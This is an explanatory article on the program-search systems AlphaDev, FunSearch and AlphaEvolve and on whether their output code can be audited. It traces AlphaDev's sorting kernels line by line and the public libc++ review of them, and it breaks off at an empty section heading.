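# Programs discovered by AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, and whether people can audit them

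## What does it mean for an AI system to produce a program that people can read?

AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are computer systems that search for programs. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, announced the first two in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. Each system needs a problem whose answers a machine can grade. It tries a very large number of candidate programs and returns the best one it finds. AlphaDev produced short routines for sorting numbers. FunSearch produced formulas for building certain mathematical objects and for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve's results include a scheduling rule for Google's data centres and a revised chip circuit.

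In all three systems, neural networks propose candidate programs, and nobody can explain in much detail why a network proposes one rather than another. The output, though, is ordinary code, which an engineer can read, test and change before anybody relies on it. Researchers disagree about how much this helps people who use the code and people who worry about the systems that produced it.

### The search system and its output program

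A *search system* is everything used to propose, score and keep candidate programs. The *output program* is the code it returns at the end, which can run without the search system.

One example comes from Google's data centres, where software called Borg assigns each incoming job to a machine. AlphaEvolve found a rule for this, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) print in *AlphaEvolve*, the system's white paper. The rule is seven lines of Python that take the processor capacity and memory a job needs, and the amounts a machine has free, and return one number. Borg favours the machine with the highest number. The rule runs without the language models that wrote it.

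Novikov and colleagues considered training a neural network to do the scheduling with deep reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward. The network would have to run each time a job arrived, and an engineer who wanted to know why a job was sent to a bad machine would have to look through a mass of learned weights. The researchers preferred the seven lines of code, partly because the code performed better.

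### Propose, run, score, keep

AlphaEvolve's main loop is six lines of pseudocode in the white paper. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and assembles them into a prompt for a large language model (LLM). The model returns an edit, which specifies a stretch of the existing code and the text to replace it. The system applies the edit and runs the resulting child program under the *evaluator*, code that a person wrote beforehand to score each candidate. It then adds the child and its score to the database and repeats the loop. FunSearch used on the order of a million samples from its model for its published results, while AlphaEvolve, which uses stronger models, can work with thousands.

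The evaluator makes this method workable even though the model is often wrong. A bad suggestion uses some computing time, but it scores poorly and is discarded. To keep the search from settling too early on one approach, the database stores the best program so far along with others that differ from it. AlphaDev fits this pattern more loosely. It builds a program one processor instruction at a time, treating each instruction as a move in a single-player game, and receives rewards for correct output and speed.

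People make many decisions before the search begins. For FunSearch, they usually wrote most of the program as a fixed skeleton and left one function for the system to write. AlphaEvolve's users supply a problem statement, a first program and an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid answers.

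A rising score also doesn't show that the search has found a new method. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) classified every edit in 121 recorded runs of four other systems of the same family. The most common kind of edit was adjusting a numerical setting. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the search. After a hundred rounds, the winning program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one. So a person has to read the output program to find out whether it contains a new idea.

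These systems belong to a field with a long history, *program synthesis*, which is the automatic construction of a program from a statement of what it must do. One branch uses random search, which *Stochastic Synthesis for Stochastic Computing* (2018) describes. The user defines a way to score programs, and the synthesiser starts from a random program and repeatedly applies random rewrites. It accepts every rewrite that improves the score and occasionally one that worsens it, so as not to get stuck. FunSearch follows the same outline, but with an LLM's suggestions in place of the random rewrites. The older method worked poorly on long programs.

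*Superoptimisation* is the automatic search for the shortest or fastest instruction sequence that computes a given function. Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, introduced it with a program that tried every sequence up to a given length, and reported that many of the results were "convoluted bit-fiddling" with little resemblance to the originals. Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, gives an example in which three Intel instructions, `cwd`, `neg ax` and `adc dx, dx`, turn a 16-bit number into −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign. Hardly anyone sees at first why this works. `cwd` sets a spare register to −1 if the number is negative and to 0 otherwise. `neg ax` sets a carry flag to 1 unless the number was zero. `adc dx, dx` then doubles the register and adds the carry, which gives −2 + 1 for a negative number, 0 + 0 for zero and 0 + 1 for a positive number. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in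 *Stochastic Superoptimization*, replaced exhaustive search with random search guided by a single score that combined correctness with speed, much as AlphaDev's reward does.

*Genetic programming* keeps a pool of programs and breeds new ones from the better ones by mutation (a random change) and crossover (splicing two programs together). Researchers had to design these operations by hand. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use an LLM instead, which also affects how the programs look to a reader. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues point out in the FunSearch paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, that a model trained on human code tends to write code with similar traits, a bias that genetic programming lacks.

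### An object, a program that builds it, a program that looks for it

A search system's output is not always what people wanted. The *cap set* problem, one of FunSearch's targets, is an example. It concerns vectors of length n in which each entry is 0, 1 or 2, with arithmetic modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. The task is to collect as many of these vectors as possible with no three on a line. Three different vectors lie on a line exactly when they sum to zero in every coordinate.

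In two dimensions, a bare answer is a list of four vectors: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). Anyone can check it by adding up each of the four possible triples. The list gives no hint of what to do in three dimensions.

A program that constructs the object could be this:

```python
from itertools import product

def build(n):
    return list(product((0, 1), repeat=n))   # every vector of 0s and 1s
```

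For n = 2 the program returns the same four vectors, and in general it returns 2ⁿ. The construction is mediocre (it gives 8 vectors in three dimensions, where 9 are possible), but a reader can see why it never fails. Three entries sum to zero modulo 3 only if they are all equal or all different. The program's vectors contain no 2s, so the entries cannot all be different, and three vectors that summed to zero would have to be the same vector.

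A program that searches for the object might shuffle all 3ⁿ vectors, go down the list adding each one that doesn't complete a line, repeat this a thousand times with new shuffles, and return the largest set. This program is only a few lines longer. A reader learns how the search works but almost nothing about the set it will find.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues built FunSearch around constructors, and their best argument for constructors is that they can be much shorter than the objects they generate. In their paper, a program of a few lines generates a mathematical object with more than 200,000 vectors. Novikov and colleagues let the user choose between constructors and search programs. They suspect that constructors suit problems with highly symmetric solutions and that tailor-made search programs work better elsewhere. For many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, they evolved search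 programs, each with a fixed time (1,000 seconds, say) to improve on the best object so far. Often several of these programs ran in turn to produce the final object, so no single file shows how it was made.

When a program matters only for the object it finds, an auditor can test the object and ignore the code. But a sorting routine or a scheduling rule is itself the product, so the auditor has to check the program.

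### Readable, interpretable, verified, auditable

Here is an invented rule for choosing a machine for a job:

```python
def choose(job, free):              # free[i] = space left on machine i
    score = [(f - job) ** 2 for f in free]
    for i in range(1, len(free)):
        score[i] -= score[i - 1]
    return score.index(max(score))
```

A program is *readable* if a trained person can follow it line by line, as they can with this one. It squares the space each machine would have left over, subtracts the previous machine's score from each machine's score, and picks the machine with the highest result.

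A program is *interpretable* if a person who studies it can predict what it will do and say why it works. When `choose` is given a job of size 5 and three machines with 10, 12 and 15 units free, in that order, the scores are 25, 24 and 76, and the job goes to the machine with 15. If only the order changes, to 15, 10, 12, the scores are 100, −75 and 124, and the job goes to the machine with 12. Each score depends on all the earlier ones, with alternating signs, so it is hard to tell where a job will go without doing the sums, and harder still to tell whether the rule would save any space over a million jobs.

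A program is *verified* if someone has shown, by proof or by checking every case, that it meets a *specification* (an exact statement of what it must do) on every allowed input. A program can be verified even if nobody finds it interpretable. It is easy to prove that `choose` always returns the position of a machine on the list, provided that the list is not empty. This requirement is a *precondition*, something that must be true of the input for the code to work correctly. A second precondition, which is easier to miss, is that the list contains only machines that can hold the job. The rule squares the leftover space, so it gives a machine that is 4 units too small the same initial score as one with 4 units to spare. This precondition holds for Google's real rule because Borg ranks only machines that it has already found capable of running the job.

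Passing tests is weaker than verification, and *superoptimisation* researchers have long had to choose between them. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) scores each candidate by a weighted sum of its running time and its mismatch with a reference program. The mismatch can be measured exactly with a symbolic validator or approximately with test cases. Testing can fully verify the sign routine above, because a computer can try all 65,536 16-bit numbers.

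A program is *auditable* if an outsider can find out, with an acceptable amount of effort, whether it is fit for its use. The practical way to check `choose` would be to replay a month of real jobs and count the machines it needs. The outsider would need the job records, and the operator may be the only one who has them, so auditability depends partly on things outside the code.

The prediction test for interpretability comes from *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), which calls a method interpretable "if a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The paper studied collections of images, and its small pilot study measured how accurately and quickly volunteers assigned new images to groups. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) bases its framework on the same idea, but warns that an explanation may be easy to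 understand because it oversimplifies, which makes it misleading.

Kim and colleagues' definition needs care when applied to code. Anybody with a pencil and enough time can predict the next output of a five-line program by working through it, so the definition depends mostly on the word "efficiently". In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) apply it to FunSearch's programs and set a harder test, which is whether a person looking at the code could have predicted that it would beat the standard method. That may be more than Kim and colleagues had in mind, though it is close to what an engineer would want to know before installing the program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues use "interpretable" in a much weaker sense, to mean that their programs are "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". A program can meet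 that standard and still fail Herrmann and Pallez's test, so part of the disagreement is about what "interpretable" means.

### What the proponents claim

Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a program is more concise than a bare solution and more useful to experts, who can read it, notice a pattern, and use the pattern to direct the next search. They also argue that code in a standard language is easier to deploy than a neural network, because networks typically need specialised hardware and because verifying that a network meets its design specification is "notoriously hard". Google DeepMind's announcement of the later system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), credits the data-centre rule with "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment", and presents these as advantages of human-readable code in general. Novikov and colleagues connect trust to the fact that AlphaEvolve's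 change to a chip circuit was written in Verilog, the language that hardware engineers already use.

Ease of deployment is the best supported of these. The data-centre rule had been in production for over a year when Google DeepMind announced it, and it recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. But a program can be easy to deploy and still hard to understand. Herrmann and Pallez found one of FunSearch's bin-packing rules so opaque that they had to run experiments to learn what it did, as they would have with a black box.

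### Timeline

In October 2022 DeepMind published AlphaTensor, a system that searched only for faster ways to multiply matrices. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) announced AlphaDev on 7 June 2023 in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*. The team had translated AlphaDev's sorting routines into C++ and contributed them to the standard library of the LLVM compiler project. The FunSearch paper appeared in *Nature* that December. AlphaEvolve followed on 14 May 2025, and other groups soon released similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Herrmann and Pallez published their critique of the bin-packing programs in 2025 and finished the final version in June 2026. In November 2025 *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) presented a large collection of constructions that mathematicians had found with AlphaEvolve. In May 2026 *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize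 Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied the system to code that computes on encrypted data. By late 2026 Google was also offering AlphaEvolve to cloud customers. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers supply working code and the metrics they want it to improve on.

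## How did AlphaDev search for sorting routines, and what does its code do?

A library function that sorts a million numbers splits them into smaller and smaller groups, then repeatedly calls a very short routine, called a *sorting kernel*, on groups of three, four or five. Removing an instruction from the kernel saves that instruction on every call. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaDev wrote such kernels, which they call fixed sorts. AlphaDev also wrote variable sorts, which accept any list up to a given length.

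AlphaDev writes assembly language, in which each line is one instruction to the processor. An assembly program copies values from memory into *registers* (a few storage slots inside the processor), rearranges them there and copies them back. AlphaDev used a small part of the instruction set of x86 processors, the family found in most PCs. `mov` copies a value, and `cmp` compares two values and records the result in a flag. A conditional move such as `cmovl` ("move if less") copies a value only if the flag has the right setting. Jumps send the processor to another part of the program, but the processor predicts which way a jump will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong. The best human-written kernels are therefore *branchless*: they use conditional moves instead of jumps.

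### A game for one player

AlphaDev plays a single-player game called AssemblyGame. The game starts with an empty program, and each move adds one instruction to the end. After every move, the game runs the unfinished program on a fixed set of test lists. The state of the game is the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after those runs.

For two items, the test lists could be (1,2), (2,1) and (1,1). Once the program has loaded both items, two registers hold those pairs. If the next move copies the second register over the first, the registers then hold (2,2), (1,1) and (1,1), and an item is gone in the first two cases. The game is hard partly because one bad instruction can ruin a program in this way.

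The game rewards correctness by comparing the program's outputs with the correctly sorted lists. It rewards speed by either penalizing each instruction or measuring the program's running time on real machines. The game ends after a limited number of moves, and the player wins by producing a program that is correct and fast.

The researchers also restricted the legal moves. Comparing two memory locations was illegal because an x86 processor can't do it in one instruction. Registers had to be first used in a fixed order, because programs that differ only in register names do the same thing. Two comparisons in a row were illegal, since the second would overwrite the result of the first. A program could also read each memory location only once. However, a 17-instruction program in the paper's supplement reads its third item twice, so presumably some runs had looser rules.

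### How AlphaDev chooses an instruction

AlphaDev extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes the state of the game as input. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, encodes the instructions so far, and a smaller part of the network encodes the registers and memory. The network outputs a *policy*, which gives a probability for each possible next instruction, and a *value*, which predicts the reward still to come. AlphaDev predicts value separately for correctness and for latency, the time a program takes to run.

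Before each move, AlphaDev runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the program in a tree where each branch adds one instruction. The search mostly follows the policy at first, then shifts towards branches with high predicted value as results accumulate. AlphaDev then picks an instruction at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited it. Training afterwards pushes the policy towards those visit counts, so the network learns to suggest instructions immediately that previously took a search to find.

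Predicting latency saves a lot of work, because timing a program reliably takes many runs. AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Training took at most two days on up to 16 cores of Google's AI chips, with up to 512 more processes playing games.

### Three items, line by line

Programmers usually build a branchless kernel from a *sorting network*, a fixed list of comparators. Each comparator compares the values in two positions and puts the smaller one first. For three items, one network orders the second and third positions, then the first and third, then the first and second. Each comparator uses one copy, one comparison and two conditional moves, so the three comparators take 12 instructions. Three loads and three stores bring the total to 18.

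Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, wrote out this routine in working x86 code and marked the line that AlphaDev's version omits. In plainer notation, with registers `a`, `b`, `c` and a spare one, `t`, it runs:

```
 1  a = first item
 2  b = second item
 3  c = third item

 4  t = b
 5  compare c with b
 6  if less:       t = c
 7  if less:       c = b      # t is now at most c

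 8  b = a
 9  compare c with a
10  if less:       b = c
11  if less:       c = a      # c is now the largest

12  a = b                     # AlphaDev's version omits this line
13  compare b with t
14  if not less:   a = t
15  if less:       b = t      # a, b, c are now in order

16  first item = a
17  second item = b
18  third item = c
```

The table follows two lists through the shorter version.

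| After line | Starting from 3, 2, 1 | Starting from 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a=3, b=2, c=1 | a=1, b=3, c=2 |
| 7 | a=3, b=2, c=2, t=1 | a=1, b=3, c=3, t=2 |
| 11 | a=3, b=2, c=3, t=1 | a=1, b=1, c=3, t=2 |
| 15 | a=1, b=2, c=3 | a=1, b=2, c=3 |

For the input 3, 2, 1, register `a` holds an outdated 3 after line 11. Line 12 would change it to 2, but line 14 sets it to 1 anyway. For the input 1, 3, 2, line 14 does nothing, so the contents of `a` matter, but `a` already holds 1, as does `b`.

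The same reasoning applies to every list. Line 14 leaves `a` unchanged only when `b` is less than `t`. At that point, `b` is the smaller of the original first item and the larger value from the first comparator, and `t` is the smaller value from that comparator. So `b` can be less than `t` only if `b` is the original first item, which `a` still holds.

Mankowitz and colleagues explain the saving with minimums. A is the first item, and B and C are the other two after the first comparator has ordered them. The human version computes the first output as min(A, B, C). Since B is at most C, min(A, B) gives the same result. They call this the swap move. In the announcement, Mankowitz and Michi say it "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". Ullrich and Hack (2024) point out in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that the usual compiler techniques for removing redundant copies would not find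 this shortcut, because it depends on reasoning about minimums and maximums.

The shortcut requires B to be at most C. If it isn't, the shorter code can lose an item. For example, running lines 8 to 15 alone, without line 12, on the list 2, 3, 1, with the 3 in `t` and the 1 in `c`, gives 2, 3, 2. The 1 is lost and the 2 appears twice. With line 12 in place, the result would be 1, 3, 2, which is in the wrong order but still contains all three items.

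Even an experienced programmer can get this precondition wrong. Justine, who writes C libraries, translated the published fragment in a way that in effect reversed its comparisons and the order of its outputs. The resulting mirror image works only when the second item is at least as large as the third, so when Justine ran it alone on 3, 1, 2, it returned 2, 1, 3. Justine then found a comment in the LLVM library's source saying that the fragment assumes its last two items are already in order, and took this to be the explanation. It can't be, because 1 and 2 are in order and the library's version sorts 3, 1, 2 correctly.

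Mankowitz and colleagues also ran a brute-force search over roughly 10³² programs, which took more than three days, and concluded that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items. That conclusion can hold only for the kinds of instruction they allowed, because *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives a branchless program of 15 instructions that uses a lookup table and some other instructions.

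### Why thirteen tests are enough

AlphaDev's test lists for a fixed sort include every possible ordering, including those with ties. Three items have 13 possible orderings, of which six have no ties, six have exactly two equal items, and one has all three equal.

These 13 tests are enough to prove that a branchless kernel like the one above sorts all 2⁹⁶ lists of three 32-bit integers. For example, the list 70, −4, 70 has the same ordering as the test list 2, 1, 2. If the program runs on both lists, matching registers start with items from matching positions, and copying keeps them matched. Each comparison gives the same result in both runs because the lists have the same ordering, so each conditional move copies a value in both runs or in neither. The program therefore rearranges both lists in the same way, and if it sorts 2, 1, 2, it also sorts 70, −4, 70.

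The argument holds only if the program just copies and compares its items, without doing arithmetic on them, comparing them with constants, or reading a register before writing to it. The items must also compare consistently with one another.

Ties need tests of their own because a comparison has three possible results. Here is an invented routine for two items:

```
compare a with b
if less:      t = a
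if greater:   t = b
if greater:   b = a
a = t
```

The routine sorts (1,2) and (2,1) correctly. On (1,1), neither of the first two conditional moves does anything, so `a` receives whatever `t` held before. Ullrich and Hack test only orderings without ties, reasoning that the order of equal items doesn't matter. This routine uses only instructions they allow and would pass both of their two-item tests, so their tests are not sufficient in general. The three-item kernel printed in their paper does handle ties correctly.

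Some of AlphaDev's other programs were tested much less thoroughly. One of them decodes VarInts, a format Google uses to store whole numbers in as few bytes as possible. Each byte carries seven bits of the number and one *continuation bit*, which is 1 if another byte follows. The number 300 becomes the bytes 172 and 2. AlphaDev found a way to test the continuation bit and clear it with a single addition. For the first byte, the program adds −128, which turns 172 into 44, and the number is then 44 + 2 × 128 = 300. The researchers checked the decoder on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. The argument from orderings doesn't apply because the program does arithmetic, so passing those 80 tests doesn't prove that it decodes every input correctly.

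### Fewer tests for longer lists

Four items have 75 possible orderings, five have 541, six have 4,683, seven have 47,293 and eight have 545,835. AlphaDev runs its tests after every move, and Mankowitz and colleagues report in the supplement that six items were enough to slow training considerably.

The well-known *zero-one principle* reduces the number of lists needed to test a sorting network. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list. If a network fails on some list by putting a 7 ahead of a 4, it also fails on the list made by replacing each item that is at least 7 with 1 and every other item with 0. This replacement never reverses the order of two items, so the comparators move the zeros and ones just as they moved the original items, and the network puts a 1 ahead of a 0.

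The zero-one principle does not hold for assembly code, because a conditional move can act on any registers, whereas a comparator moves only the two values it compares. The supplement gives a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. The program compares the third item with the larger of the second and fourth, and if the third is less, treats it as the smallest of all. This works for zeros and ones, because a value less than another must be 0. On 4, 3, 2, 1, the program puts 2 first because 2 is less than 3, and its final output is 2, 2, 3, 4.

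Mankowitz and colleagues proved that the principle holds again under an extra rule. Whenever a comparison in one of the zero-one tests finds two equal values, any conditional move that depends on it must replace that value with the same value, so the tie can't affect the result. AlphaDev can check this rule as it builds a program, using only lists of zeros and ones. This takes 64 tests for six items, 128 for seven and 256 for eight.

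The rule also excludes some correct programs, according to the supplement. The shortened three-item routine is one of them. Given 1, 0, 0, it compares two zeros at line 13 and then overwrites a 1 at line 14. The output is still correct, but the routine breaks the rule.

For the larger sorts, the researchers used a variant of AlphaDev that also learned from correct but longer programs. Its programs were shorter than the human benchmarks by three instructions for six items, two for seven and one for eight.

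### Longer routines built on the same idea

In a network for eight items, AlphaDev found a shortcut that the researchers call the copy move. It is similar to the swap move and applies to a group of three comparators acting on four values, A, B, C and D. One of the group's outputs is max(B, min(A, C, D)). Earlier comparators ensure that D is at least min(A, C), so D cannot lower the minimum. The code can therefore compute max(B, min(A, C)) instead, which gives the same answer with one fewer instruction. With A = 3, B = 1, C = 5 and D = 4, both formulas give 3. If D were 2, which the earlier comparators rule out, the original would give 2 and the shortened version 3.

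The variable sort for up to four items differs more from the human version. The human benchmark checks the length of the list and calls a separate network for two, three or four items. AlphaDev's program handles two items separately, but for anything longer it starts by sorting the first three. If there is no fourth item, it stops. Otherwise it runs a simplified four-item routine. Here too, the shorter code depends on what comes before it, because it is correct only if the first three items are already in order. Given 9, 2, 5, 4, the program first produces 2, 5, 9 and then only has to insert the 4. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute most of the saving to this simplified routine.

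### Lengths and running times

The paper gives these figures for AlphaDev's programs and the human benchmarks:

| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, human | Latency, AlphaDev | Latency, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 | – | – |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – | – |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 | – | – |
| Up to 3 items | 21 | 33 | 236,498 | 246,040 |
| Up to 4 items | 37 | 66 | 279,339 | 294,963 |
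| Up to 5 items | 63 | 115 | 312,079 | 331,198 |
| VarInt decoding | 27 | 31 | 97,184 | 295,358 |
| Competition problem | – | – | 75,973 | 86,056 |

The instruction counts come from runs in which AlphaDev minimised length, and the latencies come from separate runs in which it minimised latency. A row can therefore describe two different AlphaDev programs. The variable sorts in Google DeepMind's public AlphaDev repository have 25, 57 and 80 instructions, each more than the table lists for the same sort.

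The researchers measured latency by running each sorting program on 10,000 random inputs at a time, on 100 machines, and reading a counter in the processor. They took the fifth percentile of the measurements because interference from other work on a machine nearly always makes a program look slower than it is. The variable sorts were about 4%, 5% and 6% faster than the human benchmarks. These differences are several times larger than the 95% confidence intervals, so measurement noise probably doesn't explain them.

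The table has no latencies for the fixed sorts because the researchers used length as a substitute. They checked this by timing many correct programs of different lengths. For branchless sorts of three to seven items, the correlation between length and latency was at least 0.98. For programs with jumps, it was 0.65 for lists of up to three items, about zero for up to four, and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. AlphaDev's program for the competition problem is also faster than the human version despite having 29 instructions instead of 13, because it replaces slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. A reader therefore can't judge the speed of a program with jumps by counting its lines. Even for the branchless five-item sort, the team translated a 43-instruction version for LLVM's library instead of the shortest one, because it made for faster C++.

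### Did the search need a neural network?

The researchers compared AlphaDev with AlphaDev-S, a version of Schkufza and colleagues' random search that scores programs by their sorting errors and length. AlphaDev-S had at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev.

Mankowitz and colleagues report that AlphaDev-S never found a correct fixed sort when it started from an empty program. When they started it from a good human-written sorting network, it found programs as short as AlphaDev's for three, four and five items, and found them sooner. For variable sorts, AlphaDev found faster programs even when AlphaDev-S had a good starting point. AlphaDev tried at most 12 million programs, while AlphaDev-S tried up to 31 trillion. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that random edits keep a search close to where it began. But AlphaDev-S could only minimise length, because timing every edited program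 would have taken too long, and length is a poor guide to speed in variable sorts. AlphaDev's advantage in variable sorts may therefore come partly from optimising for speed.

Ullrich and Hack later found fixed sorts without a neural network. Their search also adds one instruction at a time, and it tracks the register contents for each test ordering. When two partial programs leave the registers in the same state on every test, it keeps only one. It also drops programs that have made too little progress towards a single sorted order. The table compares their search times on an ordinary computer with the times they quote for the two DeepMind searches.

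| Search | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | 6 min | 30 min | about 1,050 min |
| AlphaDev-S, from a human program | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | about 345 min |
| Ullrich and Hack | 0.1 s | 2.4 s | 11 min |

Ullrich and Hack could not rerun AlphaDev because DeepMind had released only pseudocode. The fastest settings of their own search can discard some of the shortest programs, but a two-week search with safer settings proved that sorting four items takes at least 20 instructions of the kinds they allowed, not counting loads and stores. Four loads and four stores bring that to 28, the length that both AlphaDev and the human benchmark had reached. For three items, they found 5,602 shortest programs, many of which differ only in the order of their instructions or the names of their registers.

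## What did reviewers find in the sorting code, before and after it was merged?

AlphaDev's sorting routines entered public software fourteen months before Google DeepMind announced AlphaDev in *Nature*. On 24 January 2022 Marco Gelmi, who later co-wrote the *Nature* paper, proposed them as a patch to libc++, the LLVM project's version of the C++ standard library. Programmers call the library's `std::sort` function to sort a list. Gelmi (2022) wrote in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* that reinforcement learning had generated the routines, but did not name AlphaDev. The library's developers reviewed the patch in public for about ten weeks, and Nikolas Klauser (2022), one of the reviewers, committed it on 8 April 2022.

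### The code under review

The patch contained no assembly code, because people had translated AlphaDev's routines into C++. With the type declarations removed, the step that contains the shortcut looks like this:

```cpp
// y and z must already be in order
r   = z < x;
tmp = r ? z : x;     // the smaller of x and z
z   = r ? x : z;     // the larger of x and z
r   = tmp < y;
x   = r ? x : y;
y   = r ? y : tmp;
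```

The expression `r ? z : x` gives `z` if `r` is true and `x` otherwise. AlphaDev produces only a list of instructions, so people also had to name this function in Gelmi's patch, `__partially_sorted_swap`, and write the comment above it, which states its precondition. The three-item routine puts the last two items in order and then calls the function. The five-item routine calls it three times, and the four-item routine, an ordinary sorting network with five comparators, never calls it.

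Translating the code into C++ made it easier to review but left the compiler to choose the instructions. Klauser, who accepted the patch on 2 February, saw no way to force Clang, LLVM's C++ compiler, to use conditional moves. So the reviewers approved source code that would usually compile to something close to AlphaDev's program, but was not guaranteed to.

### What the reviewers asked

On 26 January, Klauser asked about the weak benchmark results for four items and noted that he had not yet looked closely at the logic. Gelmi replied that the new code did very well on four items in random order. It did badly when the benchmark sorted the same ordering repeatedly, because the processor then learns to predict every jump in the old code. Gelmi suspected that real programs rarely behave like that.

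Arthur O'Dwyer (2022), another reviewer, was willing to give up some speed on tiny lists if large ones sorted faster. He added that he had not particularly reviewed the code and had only "glanced briefly" at it. He wrote this two days after Gelmi submitted the patch, and was still commenting on the benchmark code four weeks later. The commit message lists Klauser and Louis Dionne as reviewers who approved the patch, and O'Dwyer only as someone following it.

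Some of O'Dwyer's comments concerned C++ rules unrelated to sorting. When library code calls a function without the library's prefix, the compiler may also search the parts of the program where the user defined the items' types, and may pick a function with the same name there. O'Dwyer asked for the prefix on each call to prevent this.

He also noticed that the new code could copy the user's *comparator*, the function that decides which of two items comes first. A comparator can contain data, such as a large lookup table, so copying it can be slow. The library already had a test that counted copies, and O'Dwyer asked on 10 February why it wasn't failing. The old test sorted an array of ten pointers, but the new routines applied only to integers, so the test never ran them. The committed version of the test repeats every check on a second type of item and adds sorts of exactly three, four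 and five items.

Klauser also asked why the routines were limited to integers, since floating-point numbers looked likely to benefit too. The committed patch allows both, if each number is no larger than a pointer and the list occupies one continuous stretch of memory. It also requires the library's own less-than or greater-than comparison. With any other comparator, `std::sort` uses the old code.

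That last restriction makes sense because the branchless routines always make three, five or nine comparisons to sort three, four or five items, respectively, while the old routines can stop after two, three or four if the items are already in order. With a slow comparator, the extra comparisons could easily take more time than the branchless routines save by avoiding mispredicted jumps.

Allowing floating-point numbers also allows NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as zero divided by zero. Any less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a list containing NaN has no consistent order, and the C++ standard doesn't define what happens when a program sorts one. AlphaDev's shortcut might seem especially risky here, because it can lose an item if its precondition fails.

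In fact, the code above can't lose an item this way. It would lose the original `z` only if `z < x` and then `z < y` were both true. But the preceding step swaps `y` and `z` unless `y < z` is true, so afterwards `z < y` is always false, whether or not either value is NaN. The same argument applies to all three calls in the five-item routine. A list containing a NaN may come out in a strange order, but these routines will return every item.

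Dionne (2022) found the patch sensible and the benchmark gains fairly consistent at the sizes that mattered most, but he asked for changes on 7 February. He described the patch as code that made the compiler use conditional moves, which he said was "basically where the improvements come from". The later dispute about AlphaDev's speed was largely about this point.

### How the tests changed

Gelmi's first version changed one file. The committed version added or removed 526 lines in four files, 382 of them in two test files. It also added a test for floating-point numbers to the benchmark program.

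The library's main sorting test already tried every arrangement of up to eight items, including ties. However, it checked only that the output was in order, so a function that replaced every item with zero would have passed. The patch added a check that the output contains the same items as the input.

The new check catches a failure that the shortcut can produce. If a programmer ran the code above on 2, 2, 1 without first ordering the last two items, both comparisons would be true and the result would be 2, 2, 2, which is in order but has lost the 1. The old test would probably have exposed the missing step anyway, because the same code leaves 1, 3, 2 unchanged. The new check also covers any mistake that loses an item but always leaves the output in order.

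### An outside reading, and later changes

Danila Kutenin, who worked on sorting at Google, described the patch soon after the merge in *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022). He compiled the new three-item routine and the ordinary sorting network and compared their instructions. He found the copy missing from the new routine and explained that it was unnecessary when two of the three items were already in order. He had no paper to work from, so he could only guess that this was what reinforcement learning had contributed.

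Kutenin also worked out where else the shortcut could apply. The best five-item networks have up to three places where it fits, and the patch uses all three, cutting the code from 46 instructions to 43. The best four-item networks have none, so their code stays at 28 instructions. He expected no visible difference in benchmarks from removing the copies, because they take almost no processor time. His explanation therefore predicted where the shortcut would help and by how much, which is good evidence that the shortcut is interpretable in the sense used here.

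The routines have since gone through ordinary maintenance. In August 2024 Klauser (2024), in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, removed the wrapper functions that chose between old and new code and let the compiler choose by type. He kept the AlphaDev step and the comment stating its precondition. According to LLVM's log of the file, Dionne reversed the change on 20 September because it caused a slowdown, and Klauser restored it on 30 October. Klauser explained that the slowdown affected small inputs and that the change also fixed an earlier slowdown on larger ones. The log runs to January 2025 and lists no later removal of the routines.

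The simplification, as Klauser first posted it, also contains a small mistake. It makes the AlphaDev step return a value meant to indicate whether any items moved. In terms of the code above, the value is true unless both comparisons are true. By the NaN argument, the comparisons are never both true when the precondition holds, so the value is always true, even for 1, 2, 3, where nothing moves. Lists still come out sorted because the calls that the patch edits ignore the value. A person made this mistake while editing code that other people had already explained, and it is hard to see without working through the precondition.

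A different change to `std::sort` caused a more serious problem, because it could make some programs read memory outside the list. These programs used inconsistent comparators, such as ones that place an item before itself. LLVM's developers removed the change from the LLVM 16 release. The AlphaDev routines avoid this problem because they accept only the library's own comparisons and always read the same few positions.

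### How much faster was it?

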